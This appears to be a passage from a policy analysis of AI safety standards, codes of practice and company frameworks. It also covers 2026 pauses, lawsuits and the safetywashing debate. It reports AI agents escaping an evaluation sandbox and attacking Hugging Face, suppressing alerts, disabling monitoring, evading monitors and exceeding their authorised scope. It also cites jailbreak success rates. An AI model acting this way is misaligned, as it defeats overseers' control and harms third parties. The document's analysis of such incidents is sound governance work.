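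SaferAI may have lost on a different point, a catalogue of AI risks. According to ETUC, the group set aside earlier contributions for the catalogue to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Luxembourg's fact sheet lists a checklist of AI risks among the projects under development, which may be the same work. A catalogue would have suited SaferAI, which criticises companies for failing to look for unfamiliar risks, but nothing public shows who wrote those contributions.

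The evidence that would settle these questions exists but is confidential. In late 2025, the group was finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft, and a record of those requests could show what SaferAI asked for. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to leave the organisations involved, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. But their copyright policy lets contributors keep using their own text as long as this does not harm the joint work, so SaferAI might be able to publish what it submitted, even if it could not publish the replies. Asking permission would be worthwhile because a dated submission would be far better evidence than Gealy's job title.

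Even less is public about ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, whose subject is closer to the work of frontier developers. An editor has an advantage because others react to the text he presents. Companies usually have this advantage. Corporate Europe Observatory found that company representatives edited six of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a listed editor on JTC 21's progress chart. Gealy's position is therefore unusual, but he still needs the agreement of a committee on which industry is strong. The specification would also be voluntary unless a law or contract required companies to follow it.

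Gealy may have changed the timing of the European standard more than its content. Someone else could have adapted the medical-device rules, and the Act set many of the requirements. But the committee was short of technical experts, and finding another project leader with his background and an employer willing to pay for the work might have delayed the standard.

### Comments to NIST

NIST offers researchers a much easier way to take part. It publishes draft guidance and invites comments, so researchers don't need to join a national delegation, pay a membership fee or have twenty years of experience. They can also publish their comments as soon as they submit them.

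METR used this route for NIST's guidance on managing the misuse of powerful AI models. In its first draft, published in July 2024, NIST asked developers to measure misuse risk before deployment. In the second, published in January 2025, it explained in more detail how to do so, with considerably more on evaluating models, and added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

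If METR's comment had an effect, it was most likely here, because METR specialises in evaluation. The timing fits, but that is weak evidence because NIST had its own evaluation staff and received many other comments. NIST credited public feedback only in general terms. Crediting METR with a particular change would require a distinctive detail that appears only in its comment and the second draft.

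Even a clear success would have had a limited effect, because NIST's guidance is voluntary and following it does not give a company a presumption of legal compliance. The guidance is probably most useful as a respectable reference for others to cite, as OpenAI did with NIST's broader risk-management framework.

### The code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". There was no time to write harmonised standards before these duties began in August 2025, so the Act provided for a code of practice instead. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to show compliance, but one that refuses has to show compliance another way.

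The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Several were AI governance or safety researchers. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risk, and Marta Ziosi of Oxford was one of his vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair.

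The chairs of the EU code of practice had much more influence than people who only submitted comments, because they wrote successive drafts and chose which objections to accept. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The chairs could not satisfy everyone, so they had considerable discretion.

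#### How industry took part

Developers had more access to the chairs than other stakeholders did. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that the companies would work out the code's content with the chairs and vice-chairs in dedicated workshops that excluded other stakeholders. It predicted that these companies, mainly large American firms, would do most of the work.

Some separate meetings with developers can be useful, because developers know what a test costs and how their systems work, and they may not discuss their weaknesses in front of competitors and campaigners. But researchers and civil-society groups could not respond to claims made in meetings they did not attend. A company might say that a test was impossible when it was only expensive, and the chairs would have to recognise the difference themselves.

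The final code seems to reflect influence from outside the companies. It requires independent outside evaluation of a model unless the developer can show that the model is about as safe as one that has already met the code's requirements, or can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies had kept such evaluation optional in most of their own frameworks. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But the exceptions to outside evaluation leave companies some leeway, and most of Meta's competitors found the text acceptable.

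#### What changed between the drafts

The chairs published a first draft of the code in November 2024, further drafts in December and March, and the final version in July 2025. Anyone could read each version and compare it with the last, which isn't possible with the early drafts of a European standard.

The first draft of the code would have required developers to treat six types of risk as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final code requires them to address only four of these in every case. Automated AI research and discrimination are no longer separate items on the compulsory list, although developers must still look for other systemic risks.

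Researchers who study extreme risks had more influence on the code's list of systemic risks than those who study discrimination. Both groups worked outside the companies and had evidence of harm. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by the scale of a model's effects, which gave the chairs who drafted the code a legal reason to narrow the list. Companies also had less reason to oppose the narrower list, because most of their frameworks already covered weapons and cyberattacks. The drafts alone do not show which factor mattered more.

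The chairs also reduced the number of commitments for developers of the riskiest models, from 16 in the March draft to ten in the final safety and security chapter. They did this by merging related commitments and moving details into measures and appendices, so the lower number does not mean that six safeguards were removed.

#### What came from companies and what came from research

Companies supplied the basic structure of the EU code of practice. The code requires each developer to have a safety and security framework, which recognisably follows the design METR and Anthropic worked out in 2023. It also requires a report on each model, similar to the system cards companies already published.

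Research had a clearer effect on who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the four roles that a developer must assign:

- Risk oversight, which belongs to the people supervising the company.
- Risk ownership, which belongs to the managers whose work creates the risk.
- Support and monitoring, for staff who help those managers and challenge their decisions.
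- Risk assurance, for people who check whether the rest of the system works.

Schuett had recommended almost this arrangement to frontier developers in his work on internal audit. Anderljung, who had a say in the text because he helped lead the group on internal governance, certainly knew the proposal. He worked at the same research centre as Schuett and had written the paper on risk thresholds with him and Koessler.

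The Commission's report also connects these rules to good practice in other safety-critical industries, so the chairs might have borrowed them directly from those industries. But most companies had not voluntarily included the rules in their frameworks, and the group that then put them in the code included a close colleague of the rules' main advocate. This is better evidence of influence than any available about SaferAI's work on European standards.

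The code also lets developers define risk levels by estimates or by other measures, a rule that resembles the advice of Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. However, a different working group handled risk assessment, and the Seoul commitments had already allowed both methods. Anderljung's position means he could have influenced the rule, but it does not show that he wrote it.

#### Who signed

By early August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in other ways that it complied with the AI Act's rules on copyright and transparency. Meta did not sign, but it still had to follow the Act.

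According to Legal 500, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models a year later, on 2 August 2026, which increased the legal pressure behind the code. OpenAI had already borrowed some of the code's language for its governance framework that May. A proposal that the chairs accepted could therefore reach several frontier developers at once, without researchers having to persuade each one.

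### Who controlled the text?

The code's chairs had three advantages over Gealy. They wrote directly for frontier developers, while his European standard covers high-risk systems. They could settle conflicting comments without winning a vote of national bodies. They also faced no existing international standard that companies wanted to keep, although the developers' own safety frameworks gave companies some of the leverage that such a standard would have.

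The chairs' control was still limited by the Act, which determined which subjects the code could cover, and by the Commission, which had to approve the result. They also knew that a code no company would sign would be useless, so a chair who wanted a strict numerical limit on risk had to consider whether OpenAI or Google would refuse to sign. Gealy faced a similar problem because national bodies could reject his draft. But once the Commission had cited the standard, individual companies could not opt out of its legal effect and could only choose another way to comply.

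The chairs' route was open only to the 13 people the Commission picked from a small field, most of whom already had strong reputations. Anyone in a member country can comment on a European standard, and anyone at all can write to NIST, but these routes, which are the easiest to enter, give researchers the least control over the text.

The chairs' advantage may also be temporary. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard for their models becomes available. If the Commission requests one, the drafting will probably move to JTC 21 or a similar committee, where companies can send several experts and researchers have to find their own travel funding. The code would be an obvious starting draft, though, so much of the chairs' wording might survive.

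## Do developers act on the ideas they adopt?

A framework or code protects people only if companies behave differently because of it. Checking this means asking whether a developer kept its commitment, whether the commitment changed its decision, and whether that decision lowered the risk. Suppose a company promises to let outsiders attack every new model before release, and always does. It might have invited them anyway to avoid an embarrassing launch, and their testing might not lower the risk much if they get two days with a model that criminals will be able to use for a year.

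### The commitments to the White House

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what that company had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

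The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean those companies had partly promised to do what they were already doing.

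The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, because they score Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. The overall average is about 53% either way. The companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%, and on red teaming, at 35%. Their highest score, 92.2% for watermarking and similar ways of tracing content, overstates their performance because companies that made no images or audio got those points automatically.

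A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no published proof. A company with excellent security that told nobody about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their model weights. A point doesn't prove much either, since the researchers relied on the companies' own descriptions. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show whether any company changed.

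OpenAI had the highest disclosure score and full marks for red teaming. About eighteen months after the researchers' cut-off date, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is a reason not to treat a high disclosure score as a measure of safety, although the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a company with weaker models could hardly have had that accident.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

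A better test of a framework is what happens when a model approaches one of its thresholds. Anthropic faced this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

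Anthropic therefore released the model on 22 May with the ASL-3 protections. Classifiers, which are smaller models that screen questions and answers, blocked help with a narrow range of weapons. To make the weights harder to steal, Anthropic required two people to approve access to them and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

Anthropic kept its commitment, but about a week earlier it had revised its policy in a way that made the commitment easier to keep. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that the revised policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Hardly any company can fully defend against such employees, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. Still, Anthropic could relax the requirement days before it applied, so the policy didn't bind the company tightly.

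Anthropic also had reasons to act apart from its policy. Better security protects trade secrets, and a bioweapons scandal would be disastrous for a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors. OpenAI was preparing similar safeguards for biology the following month, so both companies may have been responding to their models' growing abilities. The policy probably affected the timing and the details. Without a threshold, Anthropic could have waited for firmer evidence, and it would have had less reason to introduce the security measures and the classifiers on the same day. No public evidence suggests that the policy delayed the launch.

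The safeguards probably lowered the risk of misuse, though the best figures come from Anthropic. When the company tested an early version of the classifiers on an older model, the share of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

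1 − (1 − 0.044)^50 ≈ 0.89

The company may notice and close the account, and one forbidden answer is far from enough to build a working weapon. The classifiers make misuse slower and riskier for the attacker, but not impossible.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

As written, OpenAI's rule was stricter. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards to match.

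In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Further tests supported the concern. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

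OpenAI first responded by tightening security and pausing any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

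Whether this counts as keeping the commitment depends on how one reads "halt". OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and it restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, four days before the formal designation. But the rule applies only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had announced new ones on 7 August. It could therefore end the halt almost immediately by writing a standard, and it also judged whether that standard was good enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had made a similar complaint that OpenAI hadn't said how certain it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

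Several other motives are plausible. OpenAI had just had a serious security breach at Hugging Face, and another with a more capable model would have been much worse. An official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, and OpenAI had used parts of the Preparedness Framework in the governance document it wrote for regulators in May. OpenAI may also have wanted publicity, since announcing that a model may be dangerously good at hacking advertises its capabilities.

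Even so, the framework probably changed what OpenAI did. Within a day of the finding, the company acted on a model that was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, using a definition it had published sixteen months earlier. Without the framework, it would almost certainly still have tightened its security after the breach, but it seems less likely that it would have announced the finding or kept the strongest abilities from most paying customers.

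The evidence on risk is mixed because Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests, but its misbehaviour may be harder to detect. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Researchers also set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to.

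### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed

The safeguards that OpenAI's framework required didn't prevent the July attack on Hugging Face. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked the company for about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

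The framework linked most safeguards to how capable a model was and how people would use it. If a model was rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI had to protect it against misuse before releasing it and guard against misaligned behaviour before using it widely inside the company. A test is arguably neither a release nor wide internal use, so OpenAI may have fully followed these rules and still lost control of its agents.

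OpenAI had foreseen the danger, warning in the same part of the framework that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. But it treated the ability to act for long periods without human direction as a subject for further research, so it set no separate thresholds for that ability.

Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on internal deployment and its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and hadn't monitored every run in which a model used tools. Based on later tests, it also believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate protections but hadn't applied them to the test.

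Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before resuming it. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

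OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework itself, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It appears not to have published the new version by the end of November. On 16 September, it published a procedure for disclosing misaligned behaviour, together with six reports (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). One of the incidents happened in October 2025, when a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. The public heard about this eleven months later, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

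In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It isn't clear whether they did so before or after OpenAI introduced the new system. OpenAI's November description of how it manages risk still lists sandboxes as the way to contain models during research, so containment depends largely on whether the new sandboxes are better than the one that failed in July.

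### Anthropic's promise to pause

Since 2023, Anthropic had promised in its policy to pause training if its security wasn't ready for a more dangerous model. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company may still delay a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe, but Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

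Anthropic has replaced the old promise with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safeguards. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and much of what used to bind Anthropic is now a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to study the most advanced models. It added that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also thought that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help, and governments had done less than it had hoped.

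The practical reasons are fairly convincing, because a company shouldn't promise security that it has no way of achieving. Competition explains the change less well. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is most useful when stopping would set the company back. METR's original proposal let a developer continue on the grounds that its competitors were more reckless, but only as a last resort. Under version 3, having competitors close behind is enough reason to continue, which is the usual situation in the industry.

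The newsletter *Transformer* titled its article on the new policy "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had helped word the 2023 proposal, told *TIME* magazine that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because safety methods weren't keeping up with the models. He liked the greater transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

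Anthropic's policy no longer promised a general pause, but the company still made limited ones. By the end of August, it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, which is consistent with the reasoning behind version 3 of the policy. METR's finding in November that Anthropic may have crossed its own early-warning threshold was a harder test, and the company first responded by promising a report.

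OpenAI had already allowed for a similar retreat in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It hasn't said that it used this exception for Astra.

### What caused the pauses of 2026?

In 2026, companies paused mostly because something had already gone wrong. Researchers who propose thresholds hope that companies will instead stop when they reach one.

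| When | What the company stopped | Most likely trigger | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: use of frontier models in research systems with code execution or internet tools | Incident | Very little, because OpenAI acted immediately after the Hugging Face break-in |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules | Framework threshold | How much the break-in had already made OpenAI more cautious |
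| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Incident | OpenAI also cites the Astra finding |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Incident and framework threshold | Whether either would have been enough alone |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Incident | Whether public criticism made the pause longer or broader |
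| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Incident | Which incident |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company's own safety tests | Whether its framework required this, and how much outside pressure mattered |

OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of the August pauses. On 18 August, it said that the break-in and the possible Critical rating had both added urgency to its work. In *Path to Astra*, it said that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also said its new measures were not solely a response to the break-in. All three statements can be true, but a company under criticism has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation in which its framework worked as planned.

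News agencies disagree about what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, tied it to an agent in training that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. In both accounts, an incident triggered the pause. OpenAI later complained that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, which suggests that more than a few unimportant experiments were stopped, although OpenAI was asking for common rules and so had an interest in stressing what it lost.

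OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit any of the usual categories. Reuters, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved the release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those tests concerned the model's behaviour, while the thresholds in OpenAI's framework measure capabilities. But the framework also requires adequate safeguards before release, so OpenAI may have been applying that requirement. A record of the decision could show whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group treated the failed tests as a breach of the framework or whether executives wanted to avoid another scandal that autumn.

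No pause in the table can be traced to a finding by an outside evaluator. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, but Hugging Face was the victim rather than an outside evaluator. Evaluators investigated afterwards and may have influenced the conditions for restarting.

Public pressure is much harder to rule out. Neither company gave it as the reason for a pause, but companies seldom admit to acting under pressure. By late September, both had publicly supported slowing down, and OpenAI was facing a Senate investigation. The pressure probably helped people inside OpenAI argue for a delay, even if the model's test results came first.

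### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety while it developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the break-in "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

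California brings two claims against OpenAI, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint includes OpenAI's report to the state that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

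OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson points to the technical and independent reports the company published after the break-in, its stronger safeguards and its new procedure for disclosing misalignment. These are real changes in practice, but OpenAI made most of them after the attack, and Bonta's case is largely about its conduct beforehand. He alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

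The lawsuit came too late to have caused any of the pauses in the table, but the investigation that led to it might have contributed to the last two. The Los Angeles Times dates the state's subpoena to September, and IBTimes UK dates it to October. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI may have known when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that the state would examine its records.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a court could count violations differently. The state also makes two more serious requests, that the judge order changes in how OpenAI works and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

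The case could also produce better evidence than researchers have been able to get. Outsiders have had to infer OpenAI's reasons mostly from the company's own announcements. If the lawsuit goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath. That evidence might show whether staff warned that the test environment was unsafe, whether anyone consulted the Preparedness Framework before the test, and who decided to run it. But OpenAI can ask the court to seal sensitive records, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees them.

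## Does this research mainly legitimize industry self-regulation?

California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict controls when it wasn't. Some critics think governance researchers make assurances like that easier to believe by giving companies a credible vocabulary of thresholds, evaluations and safety cases, and by lending them their own good reputation. The companies still decide what to promise, who may check it and when to change it. The critics argue that lawmakers see a published policy and an outside evaluator and conclude that binding rules can wait.

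Outside research can contribute to safetywashing, making a company look safer than it is, even when everyone involved acts in good faith. A careful evaluator makes a company look more trustworthy than a careless one would, so better research could make the problem worse.

### The critics

Siméon Campos, who later led the work on SaferAI's standard for safety frameworks, made an early version of this argument in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP). He wrote that risk management means showing that risks are below an acceptable level, and that RSPs never said what level was acceptable (simeon_c, 2023, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*). Anthropic, for example, called it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean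 one in ten or one in a thousand. If a model did survive on its own, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

He also attacked METR's suggested exception for a developer whose competitors were more reckless. He called it the "white knight clause" and said it would kill the commitments, because every AI company thinks of itself as one of the good ones.

Campos's political argument matters more here. He argued that companies could publish weak policies under the same name as METR's ambitious general design and benefit from its reputation. Lawmakers would struggle to tell them apart because they differed in details that nobody had quantified. He expected companies to promote the weak version by saying that a pause was unrealistic and would hurt innovation, and lawmakers to accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. He wanted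 to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and have each one begin with a warning that governments should not adopt it as law.

Campos had a competing approach to promote, and some of his evidence was thin. He reported estimates of up to 5% a year for the chance that a model at Anthropic's third level would cause human extinction, but these came from forecasters and researchers he had personally asked. The argument about weak policies that carry a strong policy's name doesn't depend on those estimates.

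Another critic in the same debate went further and accused AI safety researchers of misleading the public. The critic claimed that many of them believed AI progress should already have stopped, but promoted RSPs instead of saying so.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives a scholarly version of the criticism. He compares six ways of governing AI, from American courts' handling of sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary commitments, and calls the latter the weakest institutional design of the six. His definition of accountability requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification isn't good enough. In his assessment, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets all three requirements for medical devices that use AI, since it publishes summaries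 of its decisions, discusses them in advisory committees and can recall a device.

Outside researchers have improved the first part considerably at some frontier developers, and the second part a little. METR's team inside Anthropic can examine internal records and publicly disagree with the company, but it can't recall a model. Research would therefore mislead people most if they took an evaluator's access to mean that someone outside the company was in control. The ratings are Rost's own, and he warns that his six cases can't separate the effects of weak institutions from those of hard-to-oversee technology.

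### The defenders

METR, then called ARC Evals, agreed on its 2023 page about RSPs that "voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". The page describes RSPs as a first step that worried companies could take themselves, not as something designed for policymakers. On 26 October 2023, the day after Campos posted his critique, ARC Evals edited the paragraph containing these statements. ARC Evals explained in a footnote that readers had worried the group would seem to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate worldwide pause if one were possible. The footnote doesn't name the readers, so Campos may or may not have been one of them.

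The clarification shows that the researchers took the danger seriously, but its reach was limited, since a company can adopt a researcher's design without passing on the warning that came with it. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had published its policy and the British government was about to promote a similar scheme at its AI summit.

METR has worried about safetywashing in its own work too. In the 2024 online discussion about auditing Anthropic, someone from METR wrote that the group did not want to "accidentally safety-wash". METR had publicly clarified its auditing role partly to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would tell the public about anything alarming. It also states on its list of company frameworks that inclusion is not an endorsement. These disclaimers help careful readers, but probably not someone who sees only a headline about METR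 reviewing a model.

The main positive argument for voluntary policies is that they make regulation more likely. Paul Christiano, who did much of the design work on RSPs, made this argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He didn't think all companies would adopt good policies or that anyone would oversee them adequately, and he wanted the public to demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. But he argued that a published policy shows officials what companies can already do and gives critics something specific to criticize. He also thought RSPs would "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary".

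Christiano added that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder, but that in the settings where he had promoted them, the likely alternative seemed to be less action. A commenter on his post disagreed, writing that RSPs create a perception of safety and support regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

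Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, most clearly identified the main disagreement, which was whether weak early rules would lead to better ones in time. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he had called enacting good RSPs basically necessary as a first step. Replying to Campos, he agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but thought enacting them would make it easier to pass better rules later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving lawmakers new opportunities to do so. Campos thought dangerous systems would arrive too soon for governments to revise a weak first law.

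Published policies attracted criticism, as the defenders had hoped. Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance and recommended that companies define risk thresholds that others could verify. SaferAI later graded twelve frameworks, which it could not have done if the companies had kept them private.

### What each side would expect

Both sides agree that voluntary policies are insufficient, so quoting a researcher who says so doesn't show whether the research mainly legitimizes self-regulation. Each side's expectations about what companies and lawmakers would do are more useful.

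| Subject | What critics would expect | What defenders would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Developers cite voluntary policies to resist binding rules | Developers that limit themselves ask for rules that also bind competitors | Some of both, and OpenAI changed its position in 2026 |
| Later legislation | None, or laws that copy what companies already do | Laws that start from the frameworks and go further | California and New York made frameworks compulsory but left much of the content to companies |
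| Strength of commitments | Companies weaken them when they become costly | Criticism pushes companies to strengthen them | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and most new safeguards in 2026 followed incidents |
| Unwelcome findings | Companies hide, delay or ignore them | Companies let evaluators publish them, and respond | METR published disagreements and Anthropic revised reports, but it also redacted important evidence |

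#### Lobbying

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety protocol and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. Anthropic asked lawmakers to reduce the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

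Having a voluntary safety framework did not lead OpenAI to support California's SB 1047, which would have made such frameworks enforceable. But neither OpenAI's main argument against the bill nor Governor Newsom's main objection to it relied on responsible scaling policies being good enough. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead of the states, and Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

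OpenAI's response to SB 53, California's next attempt, is a better example for the critics. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI suggested that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Governance researchers had chaired the groups that wrote the code, and OpenAI was now citing it as a reason for California to require less. However, OpenAI had a legitimate interest in avoiding conflicting rules, and it was not asking for pure self-regulation, since the code supports a binding European law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month, as the defenders would have expected of a company that already published a framework.

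The companies' lobbying also changed with the political mood. Axios (2025) reported in March that the leading companies had gone from asking for regulation to talking about growth and beating China. This shift followed a change of administration in Washington, and the companies' frameworks hadn't changed enough to explain it.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In the company's announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and promised that OpenAI would work with Congress and keep supporting state laws in the meantime. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and compulsory incident reporting.

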